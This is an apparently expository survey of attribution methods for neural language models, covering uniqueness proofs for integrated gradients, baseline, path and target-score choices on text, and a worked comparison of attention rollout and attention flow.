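Friedman's theorem applies to cost functions that start at zero, have continuous slopes and never fall when someone demands more, and to cost shares that are never negative. A neural network's output can rise or fall as an input grows, so attributions have to allow negative scores. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem therefore doesn't carry over to neural networks, and that the claim about path methods is false as stated.

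Their counterexample uses a path that turns back. A simple version takes $F = x_1x_2$ with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. First $x_1$ rises to 2 while $x_2$ is 0, which leaves $F$ unchanged. Then $x_2$ rises to 1 while $x_1$ is 2, which gives $x_2$ a score of 2. Then $x_1$ falls back to 1, which gives it a score of $-1$. The scores add up to the correct total, and the method satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom like any path method. But on a monotone path from the baseline to the input, $F$ never falls as either input rises, so both scores are at least zero, and no average of such paths can give $-1$. The cost-sharing theorem avoids such cases by assuming that shares are never negative.

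Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether the claim would still hold if we allowed averages over all paths, including those that turn back. They also show that two other uniqueness claims, published in 2020, fail for the same reason.

An extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, fixes this. It forbids negative scores when moving any input from its baseline value toward its real value never lowers the output. Together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, it again leaves only averages of monotone path methods. In the proof, a smooth function on a bounded region has bounded slopes, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it rise everywhere. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity lets us subtract the added part. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along kinks.

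The claim about symmetry has a gap of its own. The axiom applies only if the two inputs have equal baseline values and equal real values, so a path is free to bend in all other cases. Lerma and Lucas construct one that does. They add a bend whose size is

$$(p_1 - p_2)^2 + (q_1 - q_2)^2$$

where $p$ stands for the baseline values and $q$ for the real ones. The bend disappears exactly where the axiom applies. They admit that the construction is artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line for it. On text, though, the axiom has very little grip even without such tricks. Two entries of an embedding table rarely have exactly the same value, and swapping them would normally change the model's output.

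### Four ways to single out integrated gradients

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves four corrected uniqueness results. Each adds to the common axioms or replaces them.

| Distinctive assumptions | Other assumptions |
|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance | The method uses a single monotone path |
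| Proportionality and affine scale invariance | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy; for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity or a stronger form of monotonicity |
| A rule for dividing products of powers | Continuity under Taylor approximation; the function is analytic |

Affine scale invariance means that changing an input's units doesn't change the scores. For example, a temperature should get the same score if we convert it from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjust the model to match. For path methods, this requires the path to have the same shape for every baseline and input, which rules out the bend that Lerma and Lucas used.

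Under the proportionality axiom, if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's credit must be proportional to its size. For $F = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 2)$, the output is 27. Integrated gradients give 9 and 18, in the ratio of the inputs, while Shapley–Shubik gives 10 and 17. If the inputs are dollars in a joint investment, the proportional split is fairer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models.

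Symmetric monotonicity compares the credit inputs get per unit of change from the baseline. If one function responds to an input at least as steeply as another function responds to some other input, at every point between the baseline and the real input, then the first input must get at least as much credit per unit as the second.

The remaining result depends on how a method divides credit for a product. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2,2)$ with a zero baseline, the output is $2^{101}$. Shapley–Shubik splits it equally, but integrated gradients give $x_1$ a share of 100/101 because it enters the product 100 times. If we require credit for all such products to be split in proportion to the exponents, and the scores for a function's Taylor approximations to approach the scores for the function itself, only integrated gradients remain. This result covers analytic functions, which have no kinks. Transformers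 built from softmax and smooth activation functions should qualify, but ReLU networks don't.

These results give sound reasons for choosing a method, but each depends on an assumption that we could reasonably reject. In the minimum example, someone who wants both necessary inputs to get credit has good reason to prefer equal shares. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think a single best method is unlikely. Economists have proved that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

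### A defence from coordinates

Apollo Research, an interpretability group, makes a more modest case in *Interpretability*, a post whose full title calls integrated gradients "a decent attribution method". The post is about attributing one hidden layer of a network to an earlier one. The vectors in a hidden layer have no obvious coordinates, so any structure that matters should survive a rotation of the axes. The group therefore adds an axiom that if we rotate the axes so that the whole vector lies along one of them, that direction must get all the credit, because the vector is zero along the others. Among averages of monotone paths, only the straight line has this property for every rotation. The proof sketch relies on Friedman's theorem without the correction by Lundstrom and colleagues, but adding non-decreasing positivity would probably fix that.

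The argument shows why adding up a token's contributions is a safer way to score it than taking the length of the vector they form. Take the earlier token with contributions of $+3$ and $-3$, and suppose that both embedding entries lie 1 above the baseline, so that the average slopes are 3 and $-3$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the token's displacement from the baseline lies entirely along one new axis, where the slope is zero, so both contributions become zero. The sum is still 0, but the length has dropped from 4.2 to 0 although the model hasn't changed.

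Apollo Research also argues that integrated gradients can take less compute than ablation. When measuring how strongly every feature in one layer affects every feature in the next, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of features for ablation, but only linearly for integrated gradients. This advantage disappears for a short prompt and a single target score, where one ablation per token takes less compute than dozens of integrated gradients steps.

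The group has no principled way to choose the baseline. A commenter on the post rejects completeness and doubts that any sensible method can have it. The group replies, without much confidence, that scores without some fixed total hardly count as attributions. I find the commenter's doubt hard to dismiss in cases like the minimum, where two inputs are both necessary and any fixed total forces us to give at least one of them a score lower than its effect under ablation.

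### What the scores can't tell a user

Even if an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, its scores may not show how the output would respond to a small change in one input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two possible behaviours, such as whether the output would rise or fall. It proves that no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

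A function of one input shows why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness fixes the score at $F(1) - F(0)$. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's climbs to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Both get a score of 1, but increasing the input slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The score depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the path, so it doesn't measure the slope at the input. Linearity extends the example to many inputs, because in a model that adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

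The theorem assumes that the baseline has values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second assumption, but linear models don't, and the scores are reliable for them.

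This is a worst-case result because it requires a rule that works for every model in the class. Trained networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the score and the slope differ in sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text, and tested whether the scores could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular data, but no method did well on images.

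Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are reliable for small enough changes. But in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show that gradients also have limits. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the set of functions that the model could be computing, and they show that a gradient is not informative when the model could be any differentiable function. Explanations become informative only under further conditions, such as a simpler class of functions.

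*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects to the focus on complex models. It proves that scores for individual inputs fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. That would suit the minimum example, where the natural answer is to credit the pair. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model repeatedly, so the paper's complaint that they offer no clear way forward is a little unfair. Their approach can take a lot of computation. In their example, detecting over 90% of the cases in which a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 evaluations.

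What a token's score guarantees depends on the question. The theorem doesn't cover how much a token contributed relative to the baseline, because that question concerns the whole distance between the two. Completeness answers that question exactly when there is only one input, but with several inputs, a token's score can still differ from the effect of removing the token, as it does for the minimum. A high score for "key" doesn't guarantee that replacing it with "keys" would make the model write "are", but running the model once more with "keys" in the prompt would show whether it does.

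## How do the baseline, the path and the target score change the result on text?

Integrated gradients divide up the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, so the scores depend on which baseline the user chooses. For $F = x_1 + x_1x_2$ with input $(1,2)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, the scores were 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. If we move the baseline to $(1,0)$, $x_1$ stays at 1 along the whole path, so its score is 0. The slope for $x_2$ is then always 1, and $x_2$ rises from 0 to 2, so its score is 2.

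| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All three rows are correct. If $x_1$ stands for an adjective and $x_2$ for "very", we use the baseline $(0,0)$ to measure what the two words contribute together, and $(1,0)$ to measure what "very" adds to a text that already has the adjective.

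The same happens if we use "The keys to the cabinets" as the baseline for "The key to the cabinets". Only one token differs, so by completeness that token gets the whole difference in output. "Cabinets" gets zero, even if it strongly affects the verb in both prompts. We don't need the integral here, because two forward passes give the same number.

*LIG* (2026), which applies integrated gradients inside single transformer layers, has a similar problem with one of its baselines. This baseline replaces the vector at every position with the vector at the position being explained. That position's contribution to itself is then zero by construction, so the paper has to estimate it another way.

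### What stands for a missing token?

Sundararajan and colleagues give two criteria for a baseline. Its target score should be near zero, so that the token scores add up to roughly the whole output, and it should carry no signal of its own. The first criterion isn't enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture can also bring a classifier's score for "elephant" to zero. If the changed picture is used as the baseline, the attributions may reflect that change.

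*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses a black picture as the baseline for images and recommends the zero vector for text. It argues that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a word with no importance would have an embedding of length zero. It also acknowledges that the zero vector, unlike a black picture, is not a valid input to the model. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in integrated gradients on a question-answering model and speculates that the zero baseline was the cause. The argument from length also seems weaker for current models, which rescale every vector before each layer, so a short embedding can affect the first attention layer as much as a long one.

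A common alternative baseline is the padding token, which fills out shorter texts so that all texts in a batch are equally long. Enguehard (2023) argues in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that training doesn't adjust this token's embedding, so it could lie close to some words and far from others by accident. He prefers the mask token. Models such as BERT are trained to predict the words this token replaces, so it has stood in for every kind of word during training. Another option is the average of all embeddings, but this represents a typical token more than a missing one and usually isn't the embedding of any token.

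*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) sets up all four baselines for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Each baseline leaves the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text unchanged, so they score zero. Otherwise, part of the total score can go to a start marker that the reader never sees.

Models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT and Llama, usually have no trained mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such models never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information. It uses a mask baseline in a model that was trained to fill in masked tokens at every position. For GPT-2, Enguehard uses padding instead. A matched prompt like "The keys to the cabinets" avoids the problem because it is ordinary text, but then only the tokens that differ between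 the two prompts can get a nonzero score.

### Points that correspond to no text

Even if both ends of the path resemble the model's training inputs, the points between them usually aren't the embedding of any token, so the gradients there may mostly reflect how the model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

The zero baseline causes a problem in models such as Llama. At $\alpha = 0.05$, every embedding has a twentieth of its normal length. The model rescales its vectors before attention, so the first attention layer produces practically the same output as at $\alpha = 1$. But the model then adds this output to residual vectors that are still a twentieth of their usual size. The attention output can therefore outweigh the tokens' own embeddings, so scaling down the embeddings doesn't simply weaken the prompt's effect. Liu and colleagues describe distortions at small $\alpha$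 in current models. They mainly point to attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention almost regardless of their content.

Integrated gradients gives every token a score of zero when the whole path lies in a flat region of a ReLU unit. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes this as another failure, but the zeros are correct for that baseline, because the output is the same at both ends of the path and there is no difference to divide among the tokens. To get nonzero scores, the user needs a baseline with a different output.

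Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes closer to real words. For each word in the text, they build the path backward from the word to the baseline:

1. Look up the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Correct each neighbour, entry by entry. Keep an entry if it lies between the word's value and the baseline's. Otherwise, replace it with a value $1/m$ of the way from the word to the baseline, where $m$ is the number of steps.
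3. Choose the neighbour that needs the smallest correction. A variant chooses the one with the most entries that need no correction.
4. Add the corrected vector to the path and repeat from the chosen neighbour.
5. At each point on the finished path, multiply the gradient by the step to the next point, and add up the products.

Suppose the word is $(1.0, 0.8)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$, $m$ is 10, and a neighbour has the embedding $(0.7, 0.9)$. Its first entry can stay, but the second lies outside the range from 0 to 0.8, so it becomes $0.8 - 0.08 = 0.72$. The path then goes through $(0.7, 0.72)$, which is near a real word but isn't one.

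The correction makes every entry move steadily toward the baseline. Enguehard points out that the numerical integral doesn't require this, although Sanyal and Ren thought it did. The correction does keep the method among the monotone path methods.

On a small sentiment classifier, the bent path reduced the average distance to the nearest word from 0.34 to 0.23. Searching for a good neighbour may matter less than it seems. When Sanyal and Ren chose the next word at random from the whole vocabulary, they still got about 90% of the improvement in a word-removal test on one set of film reviews and about 65% on another. Increasing $m$ makes the path longer instead of denser, so accuracy is also harder to control. Sanyal and Ren therefore insert midpoints between existing points, and three rounds of this cut the error in the sum from 4.9% to 1.9%.

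### Changing one token at a time

Each word still follows its own path, so the words at any one step may not form a sensible sentence. Enguehard objects to both the straight and the bent path for this reason. His method, sequential integrated gradients, handles one token at a time. The baseline for "key" is the full prompt with only "key" masked. The path moves that embedding in a straight line from the mask to "key" while the other tokens stay unchanged. After scoring every token this way, he divides all the scores by a common factor.

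Before that division, completeness fixes the score of each token:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = F(x) - F(x \text{ with token } i \text{ masked})$$

This is the ablation score with a mask as the replacement. For $x_1 + x_1x_2$, with zero as the mask, the method gives 3 and 2, as ablation did, and the scores no longer add up to 3. The common factor doesn't change the ranking, so apart from numerical error, one masked forward pass per token would give the same ranking without gradients. The gradient version took about five days on 2,000 long film reviews with BERT on a single GPU.

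Enguehard's tests also show that which path scores better can depend heavily on the baseline. He compared plain and discretised integrated gradients using three word-removal measures on three classifiers and three datasets. The discretised method scored better on 25 of the 27 comparisons with padding as the baseline, but the plain method scored better on 26 with the mask. However, the scores for gradient times input, which doesn't use a baseline, also differed between the two sets of results, so the tests probably changed too.

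These were all small classifiers. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposed another bent path and reported gains on almost all its measures for sentiment and question answering. Results for recent generative models conflict. Liu and colleagues tested plain integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 20 steps on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and two tasks. In a token-removal test, it did worse than gradient times input in six of twelve comparisons, about equally well in five and better in one. But *GrAInS* found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried on both language and vision-language models.

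The path can also begin inside the network. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) runs a model once with its prompt masked and once with the prompt present, then uses the line between the two sets of hidden vectors in one layer as the path. The model produces both ends of this path, but not the points between them. The scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. However, each position in a hidden layer may already hold information from other tokens, so a high score at the position of "cabinets" could partly reflect "key".

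### Which number should we explain?

After "The key to the cabinets", we could explain the logit of "is", its log-probability, or the difference between its logit and that of "are". The first two are related by

$$\log p_w = \ell_w - \log \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$$

Suppose a prompt token raises every logit by 1 and does nothing else, so the probabilities stay the same. The token gets a score of 1 if the target is the logit of "is". It gets 0 if the target is the log-probability of "is", because the normalizing term subtracted from the logit also rises by 1. It also gets 0 with the contrastive target, which is the same whether we subtract logits or log-probabilities because the normalizing term cancels.

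Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show the effect of the target score on the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". If we explain "barking" alone, gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last token, here "from", which calls for a verb in "-ing". If we explain why GPT-2 predicts "barking" rather than "crying", the evidence is "dog", and if the alternative is "walking", it is "stop".

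The contrastive scores came from gradients and ablation, not integrated gradients, but any of these methods can use the same target. On 12 types of grammatical contrast, the contrastive scores were generally better than non-contrastive ones at identifying the word that decides the grammar, especially when that word was far from the prediction. This doesn't prove that they describe the model better, because the model may not have relied on that word.

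With integrated gradients, the choice between a logit difference and a probability as the target score can reverse a ranking. For example, a model that chooses between two words might start undecided at the baseline. Token A raises the logit difference from 0 to 4 in the first half of the path, and token B raises it from 4 to 10 in the second half. Token B ranks higher by logit difference (6 against 4), but token A ranks higher by probability, because it raises the probability from 0.50 to about 0.98 and token B adds only about 0.02.

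| Target score | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 6 |
| Log-probability of the chosen word | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the chosen word | 0.48 | 0.02 |

B adds more to the margin, but the model was already 98% certain before B had any effect. At any point, saturation shrinks the gradients of both tokens by the same factor, but this factor changes along the path. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) therefore treats probabilities and logits as separate versions of integrated gradients. Combining these with two baselines and two step counts gives eight versions in total.

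### Answers with several tokens

A model predicts each token of an answer such as "is locked" from the prompt and the part of the answer that it has already written. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to that of the whole answer:

$$\log P(y_1, \ldots, y_k \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

We can again use this sum as the single target score, and we can make it contrastive by subtracting the log-probability of an alternative answer. Either way, we have to decide whether to replace "is" in the baseline, because it is first an output and then an input for predicting "locked". If we leave it unchanged, it gets no credit and all the credit goes to the prompt. If we replace it too, some of the credit for "locked" can go to "is" instead of the prompt.

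Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that summing only the prompt's direct scores misses influence that passes through earlier generated tokens. This matters most when a model writes out its reasoning before the final answer. For each generated token, they score every token before it, set negative scores to zero, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. They then pass each generated token's credit back to the tokens it depended on.

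For example, suppose the first answer token gets 0.9 of its credit from prompt token $a$ and 0.1 from $b$, and the second gets 0.1 from $a$, 0.2 from $b$ and 0.7 from the first answer token. For the second answer token, $b$ has a higher direct score than $a$. But if we divide the first answer token's 0.7 between $a$ and $b$ in proportion to its own scores, $a$ has $0.1 + 0.7 \cdot 0.9 = 0.73$ and $b$ has $0.2 + 0.7 \cdot 0.1 = 0.27$. If $A$ is the table of all direct scores, with zeros in the rows for prompt tokens, the matrix $A(I-A)^{-1}$ adds up the influence along all routes for every answer token at once.

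Setting negative scores to zero drops the evidence against the answer, and rescaling makes a token that barely changed the output look the same as one that changed it greatly. If we only want to know why "locked" was likely after "The key to the cabinets is", the direct scores with "is" held fixed are enough. To learn how the prompt led to the whole answer, we need to account for the intermediate tokens.

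### From thousands of numbers to one score

Scoring a token by the length of its contribution vector, instead of the sum of the vector's entries, breaks completeness and can fail to separate a decisive token from an irrelevant one. Suppose all 4,096 entries in the vector for "key" are $+0.001$, while half the entries for "the" are $+0.001$ and half are $-0.001$. The sums are about 4.1 and 0, but both vectors have a length of 0.064.

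Published papers use both versions. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) takes the length, while Sanyal and Ren take the sum. Even methods with the same name can differ. Yin and Neubig's "gradient times input" adds up the products for each token, while that of Liu and colleagues takes the length of the vector of products, so the two can rank the same tokens differently. If only the strength of an effect matters, we can take the absolute value of the sum. If the model splits a word into several tokens, we should add their signed scores before taking the absolute value.

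### What to report

Bau Lab tells its students to report the baseline and justify it. Another person needs more than that to repeat the result. For our example, a full record could look like this:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, checkpoint and number format |
| Input | "The key to the cabinets", with the list of tokens and any start marker |
| Target score | Logit of "is" minus logit of "are" after the last token |
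| Baseline | Zero vectors for all tokens except the start marker |
| Path | Straight line, 200 steps, gradient at the midpoint of each |
| Generated tokens | None in the input; otherwise, whether the baseline replaces them |
| Aggregation | Signed sum over embedding entries, without clipping or rescaling |
| Check | Target score at the input and at the baseline, and the sum of the token scores |

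The calculation is also worth repeating with a second plausible baseline. If "key" ranks first with one baseline and "cabinets" ranks first with the other, the report should give both rankings.

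## How does attention flow trace influence back to the input?

Attention flow needs only the attention matrices, which the model already computes when it makes a prediction. The top layer's weights don't directly score the input tokens, because the vectors they refer to are already mixtures of several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input, attention flow and a simpler method called attention rollout.

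### How mixed are the positions?

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT, which has 12 layers. For each position in 408 text samples, they measured how strongly the vector there responded to small changes in each input embedding, and expressed each response as a share of the total. The median share for a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. The samples averaged 58 tokens, so even the lowest median was well above the 1.7% or so that each token would have in an equal split. But some other token had a larger share at 18% of positions in layer 6 and 30% in the last two layers.

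Another of their experiments complicates this. They trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input embeddings, and the nearest token in the same sentence was the right one 93% of the time. The vector at "cabinets" therefore probably still identifies "cabinets", even if it depends mostly on other tokens in the sentence. An attention head that draws on this position might use the part that identifies "cabinets" or a part that came from "key", and the attention weight would be the same in both cases.

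Abnar and Zuidema found another sign of this problem in a small transformer they trained to choose between singular and plural verbs. Its attention weights differed clearly between positions only in the first couple of layers, and above layer 3 they were almost uniform. They suggest that the vectors at different positions may all carry similar information by then. If so, it matters little which vectors the model draws on, and we can learn little about the input from the weights in the upper layers.

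### Building the attention graph

To trace the weights back to the input, we first combine them into a graph, in three steps.

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads. Call the result $W$.
2. Add the residual connection.
3. Draw one node for each position at the input and after each layer. Connect each node to all the nodes one level below, with the weights from step 2 on the edges.

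The second step needs a short derivation. If we ignore the learned matrices that transform the vectors, a layer turns the table of vectors $V$ into $V + WV = (W + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $W$ adds up to 1, so each row of $W + I$ adds up to 2. Halving it gives

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Every position now draws at least half its content from itself. This half share is an assumption, because in a real model the attention output can have a larger or smaller norm than the vector the layer adds it to. The feed-forward networks don't appear in the graph because they don't move information between positions.

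Take a model with two layers, two tokens and two heads, and suppose that it makes its prediction at position 1. In the upper layer, the first head puts weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on the two positions and the second head puts 0.3 and 0.7, so the average is $(0.2, 0.8)$. Adding the residual connection turns this into $(0.6, 0.4)$. In the lower layer, suppose that the averaged weights are $(0.2, 0.8)$ for position 1 and $(0.6, 0.4)$ for position 2. These become $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$. With $a$ and $b$ for the two nodes in the middle, the part of the graph that matters is:

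| Node | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.6 on $a$ | 0.4 on $b$ |
| $a$ | 0.6 on token 1 | 0.4 on token 2 |
| $b$ | 0.3 on token 1 | 0.7 on token 2 |

The raw weights in the upper layer, 0.2 and 0.8, would suggest that token 2 is far more important.

### Rollout multiplies the weights

Attention rollout treats each weight as a proportion. If the output takes 0.6 of its content from $a$, and $a$ takes 0.6 of its content from token 1, then $0.6 \cdot 0.6 = 0.36$ of the output comes from token 1 by that route. We multiply the weights along each path and add up the paths:

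$$\text{token 1: } 0.6\cdot 0.6 + 0.4\cdot 0.3 = 0.48$$
$$\text{token 2: } 0.6\cdot 0.4 + 0.4\cdot 0.7 = 0.52$$

This is matrix multiplication, so we never have to list the paths. For a model with $d$ layers, rollout is the product

$$R = A_d\,A_{d-1}\cdots A_1$$

and the row for the output position contains the token scores. With six tokens and six layers, $6^5 = 7{,}776$ paths connect the output to any one token, and the product adds up all of them. The rows of each $A$ add up to 1, so the rows of $R$ do too, and the scores are shares of a whole.

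### Flow treats the weights as capacities

Attention flow uses the same graph but reads each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A flow assigns an amount $f_{uv}$ to the edge from node $u$ to node $v$, under two rules:

$$0 \le f_{uv} \le A_{uv} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_u f_{uv} = \sum_w f_{vw}$$

No edge can carry more than its capacity, and whatever enters an intermediate node must leave it. A token's score is the largest total amount that can travel between the output and that token under these two rules.

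A path can carry only as much flow as its lowest-weight edge allows, so attention flow takes the minimum of the weights along a path, while rollout multiplies them. In the example, the flow to token 1 is $\min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6$ through $a$ plus $\min(0.4, 0.3) = 0.3$ through $b$. The flow to token 2 is $\min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4$ through $a$ plus $\min(0.4, 0.7) = 0.4$ through $b$.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 |
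|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, upper layer | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rollout | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Flow, one calculation per token | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Rollout and flow rank the tokens in opposite orders, although both use the same graph. The output can send 0.6 through $a$ and 0.4 through $b$. Node $a$ can pass all of its 0.6 to token 1, and $b$ can pass 0.3 of its 0.4, so the maximum flow to token 1 is 0.9. Node $b$ can pass all of its 0.4 to token 2, but $a$ can pass only 0.4 of its 0.6, so the maximum flow to token 2 is 0.8.

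The weight of 0.7 from $b$ to token 2 also exceeds the 0.4 that can flow through $b$, but rollout uses the full weight. If $b$ instead had weights of 0.6 on token 1 and 0.4 on token 2, the flow to token 2 would stay at 0.8, but its rollout score would fall from 0.52 to 0.40.

The example doesn't specify what the model does with the information, so neither order can be called correct. The rollout order also depends on how we treat the residual connection. If we leave it out and use the raw weights in both layers, rollout gives 0.52 for token 1 and 0.48 for token 2, while flow gives 0.8 and 0.6, so both methods rank token 1 first.

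The two methods differ more in deeper models. A path of six edges, each with a weight of 0.6, contributes $0.6^6 \approx 0.047$ to rollout but can carry a flow of 0.6 on its own. The difference matters most for the token at the output position. Every edge on the path straight down from the output to this token has a weight of at least 0.5. The token's flow score is therefore at least 0.5 however many layers the model has, and no flow score can exceed 1. In rollout, the same path is guaranteed to contribute only $0.5^6 \approx 0.016$ after six layers.

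### Paths that share an edge

In the two-layer example, we could add the flows through $a$ and $b$ because the two paths share no edges. With more layers, paths can share edges. Suppose the output attends to a node $m$ with weight 0.5, $m$ attends to each of two nodes with weight 0.5, and each of these attends to the same token with weight 0.8. The smallest weight on each path is 0.5, but the total flow through both paths is also 0.5, not 1.0, because they share the edge from the output to $m$.

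A maximum flow algorithm handles the overlaps. A simple one finds a path with spare capacity, fills it until one of its edges is full, and then looks for another path, rerouting earlier flow where that makes room. When no path is left, the flow is as large as possible. We can check the result because, by a classical theorem, the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity we must cut to separate the two ends. In the example, cutting the edge from the output to $a$ (0.6) and the edge from $b$ to token 1 (0.3) separates the output from token 1, and their capacities again add up to 0.9.

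Different tokens also compete for shared edges, so the result depends on whether we calculate their flows separately or together. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) formalized the construction that the 2020 paper had left informal, and they compute a separate maximum flow for each token. These calculations don't take capacity from one another, which is why the scores of 0.9 and 0.8 add up to 1.7. Dividing by the total gives 0.53 and 0.47, but these are relative scores, not shares of anything the model computed. Metzger and colleagues warn that the absolute values have no meaning and should be compared only between tokens in the same layer of the same model.

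Solving for all tokens at once would keep the total at 1, but it wouldn't determine how the tokens split it. In the example, token 1 can receive anything from 0.2 to 0.9 and token 2 the rest, and every such split is a maximum flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, show that this happens in practice. They solved the joint problem on two versions of the same graph, one with all the edges reversed. The total flow was the same, but the token scores differed for every sentence they tried. To get exactly one solution, they add a small penalty for edges that are nearly empty or nearly full. Earlier work claimed that joint flows are Shapley values without accounting for this problem.

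### What the calculation costs

For $n$ tokens and $d$ layers, Abnar and Zuidema state that rollout takes $O(dn^2)$ operations and flow takes $O(d^2n^4)$. This notation describes how the number of operations grows, leaving out constant factors. Doubling the length of the prompt therefore multiplies the number of operations by 4 for rollout and by up to 16 for flow.

The figure for rollout covers the scores for one output position. We pass a single row of $n$ numbers down through the layers, and each layer takes $n^2$ multiplications. To get the scores for every position, we multiply the full matrices, which takes $dn^3$ multiplications by the usual method. The graph has $dn^2$ edges, and the figure for flow is the square of that. With 32 layers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, there are 32 million edges, and the figure is about $10^{15}$.

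These are upper limits, and the calculation takes seconds on short inputs. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht timed several methods on the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart." Rollout took 0.15 seconds, their version of attention flow took 2.3 and integrated gradients took 2.7. Metzger and colleagues needed 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on a personal computer for a short GPT-2 prompt, and the time rose as the model added words.

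We can't infer much from either timing about long prompts. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht collect bounds showing that the best recent algorithms need time almost proportional to the number of edges, but they still consider the amount of computation significant for long inputs. Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the graph by averaging neighbouring layers or by merging tokens, such as "predict" and "ed", into one node. This saves time but changes the capacities, so the scores will generally change too.

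### The tests of 2020

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on the verb-number model, an encoder with six layers, eight heads per layer and vectors of 128 entries. It predicted the right verb form for 96% of sentences. In an encoder, every position can draw on every other, including later ones. In models where positions can't draw on later ones, both methods are biased toward early tokens. Abnar and Zuidema added a special CLS token to the input, and the classifier made its prediction from the final vector at that token's position, so this was the output node of the graph.

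They first scored each token by how much ablating it changed the probability of the correct verb form. Then they compared the resulting ranking of tokens with the ranking from each attention method, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They repeated the comparison with gradients in place of ablation. The table gives averages over 2,000 test sentences, using the weights or scores of the CLS node at three of the six layers.

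| Compared with | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Ablation | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Ablation | Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Gradients | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Gradients | Flow | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

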